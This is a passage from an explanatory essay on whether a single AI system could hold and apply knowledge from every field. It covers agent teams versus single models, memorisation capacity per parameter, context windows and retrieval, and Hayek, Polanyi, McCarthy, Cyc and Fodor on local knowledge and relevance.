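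Many earlier successes for teams came from comparisons with a single answer from one model. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine its answers, for instance by majority vote. In one of the studies, single answers averaged 67.0%, five agents debating averaged 71.5%, and a vote among five answers averaged 74.7%. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a gain of 1.5 points for a team, which could easily be due to chance. When the team got two to three times as much computing power, it only matched the single agent.

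The best result for teams comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave copies of a small model twelve hours on each of twelve hard technical tasks, such as speeding up code or formalising a proof, and a program scored every attempt. They compared different ways of organising 100 agents. Ten teams of ten, whose members posted notes on a shared forum, beat 100 agents working alone on ten of the twelve tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested that arrangement. In a separate comparison of teams, adding a manager made the results worse.

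The explanation is partly statistical. The expected best score from N attempts is roughly the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and that multiple grows slowly with N. On one task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of 100 agents should then score about 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8, or 82, and the best of ten teams about 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5, or 92. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected score is just its average.

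Sharing notes itself also helped. On the same task, a team averaged ten points more than the best of ten lone agents. But Wang and colleagues matched only the number of agents and hours, not the number of tokens used. Their method also needs a program that can recognise the best attempt, and the farmer doesn't have one.

Copies of one model are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes, so a hundred agents rarely provide a hundred independent opinions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a group add independent evidence. The title refers to the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as the group gets bigger.

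### Whether a patchwork would be aware of context

Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a network of agents as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. A network could pass this test and still not satisfy the central-system claim. In their financial example, agent A already knew which kinds of information the report needed. If the farmer's question went to a similar group, A might ask about the wind and the contract but never consult the agent that knows about bees.

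A market of agents without a coordinator is even less like a single system that brings together knowledge from every field, because nothing in it ensures that the relevant facts are ever combined in one decision.

A patchwork of agents has a better chance if they can all read one common store and a single agent makes the decision from the original documents. It would then pass the test of memory and decision as well as a model with its harness does. But the deciding agent would need to understand something of every field, so it would be doing most of what the claim requires of a central system, and the other agents would be assisting it.

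Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's analysis shows that agents' messages can add new information about the answer only if the agents see different context, though the extra thinking may still help when they all see the same context. Agents with different information still have to pass it on and use it properly. He tested this by dividing the evidence for each question among debating agents. They did better than a group that used less compute and didn't communicate, but worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. The test used one open-weight model, and stronger ones may do much better, but the result suggests that having all the evidence somewhere in the group is not enough.

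A patchwork of agents has an advantage over a single model because, as Tomašev and colleagues describe it, it can include people who do narrow jobs for it. One of them could be the neighbour who moved his beehives last week. An agent that had a reason to ask him would learn something that isn't in any document.

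## How much of the world's knowledge one system could hold

An agent doesn't need to know about a neighbour's beehives in advance if it can ask him, but it can't ask somebody about every fact. The claim that one system could bring together knowledge from every field assumes that the system can hold that knowledge, either in its parameters or in a store it can search.

### Bits per parameter

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure how many bits of factual information a language model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and workplace. The details were random, so a model could only know them by storing them. With 200 possible birth cities, the birth city contributes log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. The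 birth date adds 16.04 bits, the university 8.23, the subject 6.64, the employer 8.04 and the choice of pronoun 1. The workplace adds nothing, because it is always the city where the employer has its headquarters. The total is 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same figure in a later version of the test.

Allen-Zhu and Li turned these details into short biographies with varied wording and trained models on them from scratch. They calculated how many bits a model must have stored to predict the details as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when each fact came up 100 times.

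Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation of random strings instead, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits to write down. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4, someone with the model needs only 2 bits to write the token down, and the model has memorised the other 9. The researchers added up these savings over all the strings, and used larger and larger sets of strings until the total stopped growing.

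Random strings have no meaning, so the 3.6-bit figure measures raw storage. The 2-bit figure measures facts that appeared in many wordings during training and that the model can give in answer to a question, such as when a person was born. It is the better guide for the farmer, who wants a question answered about the rules on spraying near streams rather than the rules repeated word for word.

At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters would hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, they would hold 450 gigabytes. These figures are extrapolations, because both experiments used much smaller models. A real model also needs some of its parameters for grammar and reasoning.

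Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain about 20 billion words and less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would take up less than 1% of the 250 gigabytes. They don't derive the number of bits, about two-thirds of a bit per word, so it is closer to an educated guess than a measurement.

*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week web crawl that collected 2.14 billion pages. The text alone takes up about 6.4 terabytes when compressed, 26 times as much as a trillion parameters could hold at 2 bits each. A lot of this text is repetition, advertising and small talk, so the amount of knowledge that wouldn't fit is smaller than the ratio suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

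The amount of training text needed may be a tighter limit than storage. Suppose a developer wanted a model to know the same six details about each of the world's 8 billion people. At 2 bits per parameter, those details would fit into about 190 billion parameters. But Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biography is 54 words long, so presenting every biography 1,000 times would take about 430 trillion words. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model that trained on 15 trillion tokens.

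Ordinary text also repeats some facts far more than others. Allen-Zhu and Li think that a single pass through a large web archive might state the capital of the United States a million times. The clause in the farmer's contract would appear once, if at all. Useless text further reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, models stored only a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge that came up 100 times as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address identifies a page as Wikipedia's, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

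Companies often compress finished models to make them cheaper to run. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits did no harm, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The damage can be hard to notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily compressed small models still write rare words they can no longer define. Mixture-of-experts models lost less capacity, with a drop of only a factor of 1.3 for 32 experts, although each token used less than a tenth of the parameters.

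### What real models know

Tests that use invented people are well controlled, but they can't show how much a commercial model knows. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 201 models on them. Some of the harder questions ask when a little-known museum or journal was founded. Others name a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and ask for their research area and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning.

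Among models with a known number of parameters, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. Better training can help a small model find a proof, but the model can't deduce a fact such as the year a museum opened.

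GPT-5.5 Pro scored highest among the models Li ranks, at 83.4%. On the most obscure questions, the best models scored between 22% and 28%. Those scores are low partly because Li built that level from questions that an earlier test model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, couldn't answer. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses. A model gets no credit for answering "I don't know", which may be why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, lower than the older Opus 4.6 at 73.5%. Li thinks this is mostly because the newer model refuses to answer more often. The test is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure what share of the world's facts a model has stored.

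Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts. That is about 140 times the 7 billion parameters that Allen-Zhu and Li think would be enough for Wikipedia and the textbooks. The two estimates cover different facts, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is already bigger than even the larger estimate requires. So one model could plausibly hold what is in the standard reference works of every field, though it's much less likely to hold every minor local record, such as the minutes of every parish council.

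### A million tokens in view

A model can also use text it never trained on if that text is in its context window. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of a million tokens, enough for 100 research papers of 10,000 tokens each. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) counts 3.5 million science and engineering articles published in 2024. The count includes the social sciences but not the arts and humanities, according to Science-Metrix's *Bibliometrics indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*. At that rate, researchers publish 100 papers about every 15 minutes, and one year's papers would fill the window 35,000 times. The Harvard Library books in *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), which total 242 billion tokens, would fill it 242,000 times.

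A year of scientific papers comes to about 35 billion tokens, less than a quarter of 1% of a training set of 15 trillion. A company could therefore easily train a model on them, but the model would retain only part of their content and could process only a tiny fraction of the text at once. Raising that limit, called the context window, takes a lot of computation. In the standard design, the network compares each token with every earlier one, so a million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples that number.

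Having text in the window also doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. A common test, MRCR v2, hides several near-identical requests in a long conversation, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal. The model then has to reproduce the answer to one of them, say the third. These are scores for three OpenAI models on the version with eight requests:

| Length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
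|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% | |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% | |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% | 96.3% |

The figures for the two older models come from the software vendor CodingFleet, which copied them from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5. Astra's figures come from Willison. GPT-5.4 lost most of its accuracy as the text got longer, an effect researchers call "context rot". Astra showed almost no context rot on this test.

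Other companies' results are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, up from 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Yet the newer Opus 4.7 scores only 32.2% in OpenAI's table. Opus 4.7 may be worse at this, but different settings or a different version of the test could also explain much of the drop. R&D World warns that the scores are self-reported and that older results are hard to compare with those from the harder version, which has eight requests. It is safer to compare one model's scores at different lengths. Google's own figures for Gemini 3 Pro fall from 77% at 128,000 tokens to 26.3% at a million.

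Astra's score is strong evidence that it can find a passage when given an exact description of it. Reasoning over a whole document is harder, and Artificial Analysis found Astra worse at it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Keeping up to date

Astra's knowledge ends in April 2026, so it was five months out of date when OpenAI released the model in September. If a regulator had ruled in June that farmers must leave ten metres unsprayed beside streams instead of five, Astra's parameters would still contain the five-metre rule, and the model would have no way to detect the change.

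The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The software splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns the question into a list too, finds the passages whose lists are closest, and puts those passages in the context window. The document store can be as large as a company is willing to pay for, and an error in a document can be corrected by replacing that document. Retrieval also helps with little-known facts that models can't reliably recall from their parameters, according to work by Mallen and colleagues (2023) that Li cites.

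A store of knowledge also has to be up to date. The August web crawl contained 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so new crawls still find pages that even a very large archive had missed. The August crawl ran from the 7th to the 20th and came out on the 24th, when its pages were already between four days and two and a half weeks old. That is recent enough for most regulations, but the system needs a live connection to the forecast to report this afternoon's wind.

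Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its parameters, much as a doctor can look up a new drug without learning to recognise its side effects. Continual learning would change the parameters as new information came in, but new training can damage old knowledge because the same parameters contribute to many answers.

Suppose a tiny network has three parameters, a, b and c. It answers an old question with a + b and a new one with b + c. The correct answer to the old question is 10, and after training on it, a and b are both 5 and c is 0. The correct answer to the new question is 3, but the network gives 5. Training on the new question alone lowers b and c by 1 each, to 4 and −1. The network now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 10 to 9.

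The network could have held both answers, since 5, 5 and −2 would have worked. It lost the old one because the new training included nothing to preserve it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can prevent much of it by mixing old examples into the new training, but this makes every update more expensive. Real models lose facts in a similar way. Li cites a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that models retain less factual detail after each further round of training.

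The need for repetition is a problem here as well. If a fact has to appear hundreds of times before a model stores it efficiently, the model will retain little from a single message saying that the hives have moved. A developer could reword the message hundreds of times, but somebody would have to decide which of the day's messages to reword. However, Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch, and a large model that already stores a lot of knowledge may need fewer repetitions.

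For now, companies mostly work around the problem by saving text outside the parameters. When a long session fills the window, a feature called compaction replaces the older part with a summary, as The Decoder describes for Opus 4.6. A summary can leave out a crucial detail, just as one agent's report to another can. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a different method for its coding tool, Codex, which can save earlier context and retrieve it later. That should lose less than a summary does, but the model still has to look up the saved text. It doesn't gain lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. New information enters the parameters only when the company trains them again, and OpenAI has already replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

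### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Regulations and research papers at least exist as text, but Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy depends on does not exist in any one place. He was responding to Oskar Lange, an economist who had defended a form of market socialism, and wanted to show why a central board couldn't plan an economy well even if its members were brilliant.

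Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But he thought people also rely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and that nearly everyone has some that nobody else has. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Somebody in a factory knows that a machine is idle, or that a colleague has a skill nobody is using. These facts change from day to day. A central board would receive them as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. He concluded that the board had to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

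The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought he could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up and manufacturers use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know why. Prices would be less help to the farmer. He could learn from them that a pesticide has become scarce, but not that there are now beehives on the other side of his fence.

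Hayek's point about statistics applies much less to a language model than it did to a planning board. The board needed totals because nobody could read all the reports behind them. Suppose a chain has 500 shops, and each manager writes 40 notes a day about things like a broken freezer or a street festival next weekend. If the average note is 50 tokens long, the day's notes come to a million tokens and would fit in Astra's context window without anyone summarising them. But at one minute per note, the managers would spend a combined 333 hours a day writing. They would also leave out anything that didn't seem worth a note, and some notes would be out of date before anyone acted on them.

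The managers could write their notes if they had time, but Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about knowledge that people can't put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others, but they can't say how. His best-known example, from an earlier book, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards it, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Most cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help anyone to ride.

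Knowledge that people can't put into words was a serious obstacle for expert systems, because their makers had to get specialists to state what they knew as rules. Neural networks avoid this problem to some extent, since they learn from examples. Nobody has ever written down a full set of rules for recognising a face, but networks learned to do it from photographs. So a machine may still be able to learn a skill that people can't describe, provided there are recordings of people using it. There are billions of photographs for learning to recognise faces, but there may be no recordings at all for learning to judge by touch whether a branch will bear fruit next year, and reading every book on pruning wouldn't make up for that.

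### Bringing local knowledge to the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think AI will change the balance that Hayek described. Their slides from a September 2025 workshop start from the idea that an organisation should put knowledge and decisions in the same place. It can let the people who have the knowledge decide, as Hayek recommended, or move the knowledge to whoever decides. Hitzig works at OpenAI, so she sees the technology more closely but also has a stake in its importance.

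Their model has a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs" who know their own circumstances. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, summarises how AI changes it. Headquarters can acquire local tacit knowledge without leaving the decision to the person who had it, and can process more information and so coordinate more people. In the chain of shops, the company could record sales, deliveries and conversations automatically instead of asking managers for notes. A system could then learn from years of a good manager's orders how she reacts to a festival or a heatwave, even if she couldn't explain it.

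This answers much of Polanyi's difficulty and part of Hayek's. Recordings of the manager's past work can teach a system her skill, but they don't include what a customer told her in the car park this morning, unless the company records there too. The cost of collecting a fact also matters more when the fact will soon be out of date. It may be worth putting a sensor on every freezer, because freezers break down every year, but not monitoring everything that might affect a shop only once.

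Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. This evidence is fairly weak support for the idea that AI is centralising knowledge, because firms can also grow through mergers or because big companies can afford more computers. They also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation.

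They also warn that centralisation can reduce people's incentive to invest in their own skills. A manager who expects the company to copy everything she learns has less reason to learn it, so a system that copies what managers do could have less local knowledge to copy. Hayek thought that if someone else was to make a decision, they needed the active cooperation of the person with the local knowledge. Better technology reduces the need for cooperation but doesn't remove it. A tracker on the hives would send their location to the farmer's system without anyone mentioning it, but only if the neighbour agreed to fit one.

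## Finding what is relevant in a given case

Even if the farmer's system stores the location of the hives, it may not use that fact when he asks about spraying. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gives an extreme example of advice that leaves out what matters most. MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of dehydration from the cholera long before the two weeks were up.

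Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But it could represent only things like bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics. It had no way to represent death, so it couldn't infer that two weeks was too long, and it couldn't detect that the case was outside its competence. Its advice was safe only because a doctor was deciding what was relevant. McCarthy expected the doctor to notice, for example, that the diarrhoea needed treatment too.

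Today's language models are trained on plenty of text about dehydration, so they don't lack the knowledge that MYCIN lacked. They still have to apply the right piece of it to each case.

### McCarthy's logic of context

McCarthy gave a Turing Award lecture on generality in 1971 but couldn't produce a satisfactory written version. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, which he published in 1987, says the problem was almost as unsolved as ever. He wanted a general database of common sense that any program could consult. A fact in it should be usable for purposes nobody foresaw when entering it. For example, the fact that colliding objects make a noise can help someone make a noise, avoid one or explain one. It can also help a listener who heard brakes but no crash conclude that two cars didn't collide.

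Nearly every general statement has exceptions. Birds can fly, but not if they are penguins, or dead, or have their feet set in concrete, and it is easy to think of more exceptions. McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that a bird can fly unless something it knows implies otherwise. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning because learning a new fact can remove an old conclusion as well as add new ones.

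He also proposed making contexts part of the logic. In his 1993 paper *Notes on Formalizing Context*, ist(c, p) means that statement p is true in context c. "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" is true in the context of American legal history. The number of Holmes's wives is 0 in the first context and 1 in the second. A program can store all of this without contradiction.

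Separate contexts would be useless if nothing could pass between them, so McCarthy added "lifting" rules, which carry statements from one context to another and change them where necessary. His worked example uses toy blocks and goes roughly like this:

1. A general theory says that if one thing is on another, it is also above it. The theory doesn't mention time.
2. A separate record says that block A was on block B at noon.
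3. The program enters the context "the situation at noon", where the record becomes simply "A is on B".
4. A lifting rule brings the general theory into that context, and the program concludes that A is above B.
5. The program leaves the context and adds the time back, which gives "A was above B at noon".

McCarthy thought there was no outermost context in which a statement would be free of assumptions. For example, "The book is on the table" assumes some gravity, and someone could ask how much a spacecraft needs before "on" applies. A reasoner can always step outside its current context and question its assumptions, as people did when they imagined weightlessness long before anyone went into space.

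This logic determines what a program may conclude once it has picked a context, but not which context it should pick. McCarthy admits that it is an entirely open question when and how a system should step outside its context. In the farmer's case, a program could use the logic to apply a fact about bees to a decision about spraying, but it would first need some other way to identify bees as relevant.

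### Why Cyc split its knowledge into thousands of contexts

The Cyc project set out to build roughly the kind of common-sense database McCarthy wanted. From 1984, a team led by the AI researcher Doug Lenat wrote down everyday knowledge by hand in a logical language. At first they kept all the rules in a single store, where each had to be compatible with every other. Lenat (1998) recalls in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that fitting in new rules became harder and harder, and that in 1989, when the store passed 100,000 rules, the team divided it into hundreds of contexts called microtheories. According to Cycorp's *Microtheory*, each one groups statements that share a set of assumptions and is meant to be consistent within itself. Two microtheories may contradict each other, as everyday physics and formal physics do.

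Lenat lists more than twenty hidden assumptions behind the ordinary rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella". Among them are that the person is not a baby, has a free hand and is about to go out, that the wind is below hurricane strength, that umbrellas have been invented, and that the rain is water rather than the ammonia of another planet. Writing all these assumptions into every rule about rain would be hopeless, but they can be stated once in a context that applies to all those rules.

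Contexts also help with relevance. Lenat says that working inside one lets a reasoner ignore 99.999% of what it knows. But the reasoner can miss a conclusion when the statements it depends on are in different contexts. Suppose one context contains the fact that the hives are by the fence, another contains the rule that spray near hives kills bees, and the farmer asks his question in a third. The program can't draw the conclusion unless it can lift both statements into the third context. Lenat reports this kind of failure in Cyc, where lifting took so much computation that the team only ever permitted trivial cases.

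Lifting takes a lot of work, partly because the statement may have to change when it moves to another context. In a context about infantry combat that assumes everyone is a man, a rule might be that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. In a general context, it has to become "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". People adding knowledge also had to choose the right context for each new statement, and careless choices led to wrong answers. Large contexts let in too much irrelevant material, but making them smaller meant constant lifting. To solve these problems, Lenat proposed placing every statement along twelve dimensions, such as time, place, culture and topic.

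*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that by 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts and tens of millions of hand-written statements. It also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, up from 20 in 1989. One looks up chains of location to tell at once that Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new kind of problem, the team asked experts how they avoided the slow reasoning, and often built another reasoner from the answer. A general theorem prover could in theory handle whatever the specialised reasoners couldn't, but the team switched it off about ten years before the paper, after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row.

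Cyc's history suggests that a central system can contain conflicting accounts of the world as long as it keeps track of where each applies. Cyc uses contexts and specialised reasoners to avoid searching through everything, but people had to design nearly all of them. In *CYC*, the philosopher Jack Copeland found the project's answers to the older philosophical problems about changing and inconsistent beliefs disappointing. Cyc's history doesn't show that a system that learns from data would need as much human help.

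### Fodor's argument that relevance has no limits

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to think that the difficulty isn't specific to Cyc's design. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) divides the mind into input systems, such as vision, and central systems, which decide what to believe and do. Input systems are "encapsulated", meaning that they use far less information than the person has (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Modularity of Mind"). In a well-known illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system doesn't use the measurement. Ignoring most of what a person knows helps make vision fast.

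Central systems can't take this shortcut, because a belief may need support from anywhere. Applied to the central-system claim, Fodor's reasoning becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Any fact may turn out to bear on any belief.
2. How well a belief is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs.
3. No finite process can check everything.
4. So no mechanism finds everything that is relevant.

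Fodor based his account on science, where a discovery about plants might in principle help settle a question in astronomy. In the smaller example of the orchard, a conversation about a neighbour's boxes unexpectedly affects a decision about moths if the boxes are beehives.

The second premise is that what a fact is evidence for depends on what else a person believes. Suppose the neighbour's bees die the day after the farmer sprays. If the farmer believes that the wind was blowing towards the hives, the spray is the simplest explanation. If he also believes that the neighbour had closed the hives that day, he has to explain how the spray got in, and disease becomes more likely. A label attached to a single fact therefore cannot specify once and for all what that fact is evidence for.

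Finally, the number of combinations grows very quickly. A system with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs to consider and about 167 billion groups of three. Fodor used considerations like these to argue that cognitive science had little hope of explaining central systems, but his claim was about psychology, not about what engineers can build.

The weakest step is from premise 3 to the conclusion, because finding something doesn't always require checking everything at the time of the search. With an index, a reader can find every mention of bees in a thousand-page book without reading the whole book. But an index works only for topics its maker expected, so it doesn't help with the surprising connections Fodor had in mind.

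Premise 3 is also less certain for language models than it was for the programs of 1983. A standard model compares all the tokens in its context window with one another, so it does crudely check all the text it is given, as long as that text fits in the window. But each comparison only produces a score for how much one token should influence the model's processing of another, and a useful fact can get a low score. The model also can't separately examine every possible combination of facts.

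### What an action leaves unchanged

Researchers often call Fodor's difficulty the frame problem, a term that originally had a narrower meaning. McCarthy used it for the problem of specifying what an action doesn't change. When a robot paints a block, the block stays where it is, but a program using pure logic can't assume this without an explicit rule. For two actions, moving and painting, McCarthy needed two rules for what changes and four for what stays the same. With a hundred actions and a hundred properties, a programmer would have to write about 10,000 rules, nearly all of them for what stays the same.

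Nonmonotonic reasoning helps here too, because a program can assume that nothing changes unless a rule says it does. This greatly reduces the number of rules people have to write, but it makes missing rules more dangerous. If the farmer's system has no rule saying that spray can drift, it will assume by default that spraying leaves the neighbour's field unchanged.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem in the 1980s with a story about robots. A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that considers the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working out that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but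 it blows up while listing the effects it should ignore. Deciding that a fact is irrelevant also takes time, so a practical system has to ignore most facts without considering them.

Stephens (2014) describes the frame problem as the question of when to stop considering evidence before accepting or rejecting a belief. The farmer will never spray if he keeps checking until he can't possibly have missed anything, but he may kill the bees if he stops as soon as he has checked the wind. The right time to stop depends partly on what he would have found next, which he doesn't know.

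Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and one of the earliest critics of AI, thought this problem showed a basic mistake about how people think. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, he argued that people don't deal with the world by applying rules to stored facts. Suppose a programmer gives a machine a description of a typical birthday party that marks presents as relevant and the colour of the carpet as irrelevant. To use the description, the machine must first recognise that it is at a birthday party, and to do that it must pick out the relevant features of the room. Another stored description could list those features, but the machine would then need a way to select that description, and so on without end.

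Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they have bodies, needs and long practice in a shared world. An experienced beekeeper walking past an orchard notices the sprayer because of what he cares about and what he has seen before, without searching a list of facts about sprayers. This is a convincing description of skill, but it doesn't establish that a machine would need a body to do the same. Dreyfus's regress argument applies to systems that must select a description by consulting another description. It is much weaker against a neural network, which can go from input to response without looking up a rule for choosing rules.

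### How good does the search have to be?

In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker replies to Fodor that people don't find everything that is relevant either. Fodor's examples of unlimited relevance come from science, and Pinker points out that science is the work of a whole community over a very long time. An ordinary person using common sense achieves nothing like it, so the gap between human thought and what a computer can do may be an illusion.

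Other philosophers dispute different parts of the argument. Dietrich and Fields object that Fodor's view commits him to ideal rationality, which they consider incompatible with the idea that the mind computes. *Contra Isotropy*, a thesis on Fodor's first premise, argues that neither ordinary people nor scientists act as if any fact might bear on any other. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Peter Carruthers maintains that nothing in principle rules out a solution and suggests dividing the problem into smaller ones. He concedes that solving it would take a worked-out computational model of the human mind.

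These replies refute the strongest form of the conclusion. If "aware of context across all domains" means never missing a relevant fact, no person or machine could manage it, and the central-system claim would be trivially false. The claim is worth discussing only if it means something like finding what a good group of specialists would find in the time available.

That is still a high standard, and people's failures don't make it easier to reach. Stephens notes that, in many studies, people revise their beliefs far from coherently. But people in different professions make up for some of one another's omissions. The lawyer who forgets about bees may be working with a beekeeper. MYCIN had a doctor to catch what it missed, but a central system that replaced the specialists would lose that protection, so it would need to miss less than any one of them does.

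The harm an omission can do also matters. Suppose 20 facts bear on the farmer's decision and his system finds 19. If the missing fact is the hives, its advice may be worse than none, because he will have stopped worrying.

### Learning relevance from data

Language models learn from text, rather than from a hand-written rule, that bees matter when someone sprays an orchard. Warnings about bees are common in writing about pesticides, and a network has to pick up such connections to predict text well. In 1987 McCarthy wished good luck to anyone who wanted to replace general rules with examples, analogy and similarity, and asked for precise proposals about how this would work. Neural networks are a fairly precise proposal, and they have gone much further than Cyc did. A good current model would probably mention bees when answering the farmer's question, without being asked about them.

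Training helps less with facts that matter only in one place. Suppose the neighbour sent a message last week saying, "I've moved the boxes up to your top fence." Even a model with thorough knowledge of pollinators has to connect "boxes" with hives. If the message is in a document store, the software has to retrieve it first, and a search for text similar to "Should I spray this afternoon?" could easily return weather reports and product labels instead. The model could do better by listing what might matter, then searching for each item, including hives. The search would then depend on the list, so general knowledge would help the model find the message but wouldn't guarantee that it does.

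Another difficulty, according to Lenat and Marcus, is that people rarely write down what everyone knows. Millions of web pages discuss cats, but hardly any mention that people believe cats can breathe. In 2023 ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they then asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. It also gave a wrong answer about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Lenat and Marcus selected these few failures of an early model and were promoting an alternative, so the examples are weak evidence about today's systems. They do show that a model can produce a fact in one answer and fail to use it in the next.

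### Tests of distraction and of missing facts

Researchers have tested systems for two kinds of mistake, using a fact that doesn't matter and missing one that does. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by about 17% for the least affected model and about 65% for the most affected.

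One explanation is that models learned to use every number in a problem because school problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed. An earlier Google study of the same weakness found that telling a model to ignore irrelevant information helped, which suggests that at least some of these mistakes came from misjudging what the question required.

*NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, tests whether models miss relevant facts in long texts. For example, a text mentions in passing that a character lives next to the Semperoper, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The Semperoper is an opera house in Dresden, but the text doesn't include that fact, and the question shares no important words with the sentence that answers it. GPT-4o got 99.3% right with short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.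 The models could make the connection in short texts but often failed to when there was more text to search.

This is much closer to the farmer's problem than the long-conversation test on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, because the question doesn't describe the sentence that answers it. However, the kiwi and Dresden results are for models from 2024, and models trained to reason at length have improved enormously since then, so those results don't show how often Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would make the same mistakes. Tran and Kiela's 2026 test with irrelevant sentences doesn't show this either, because it used a small model.

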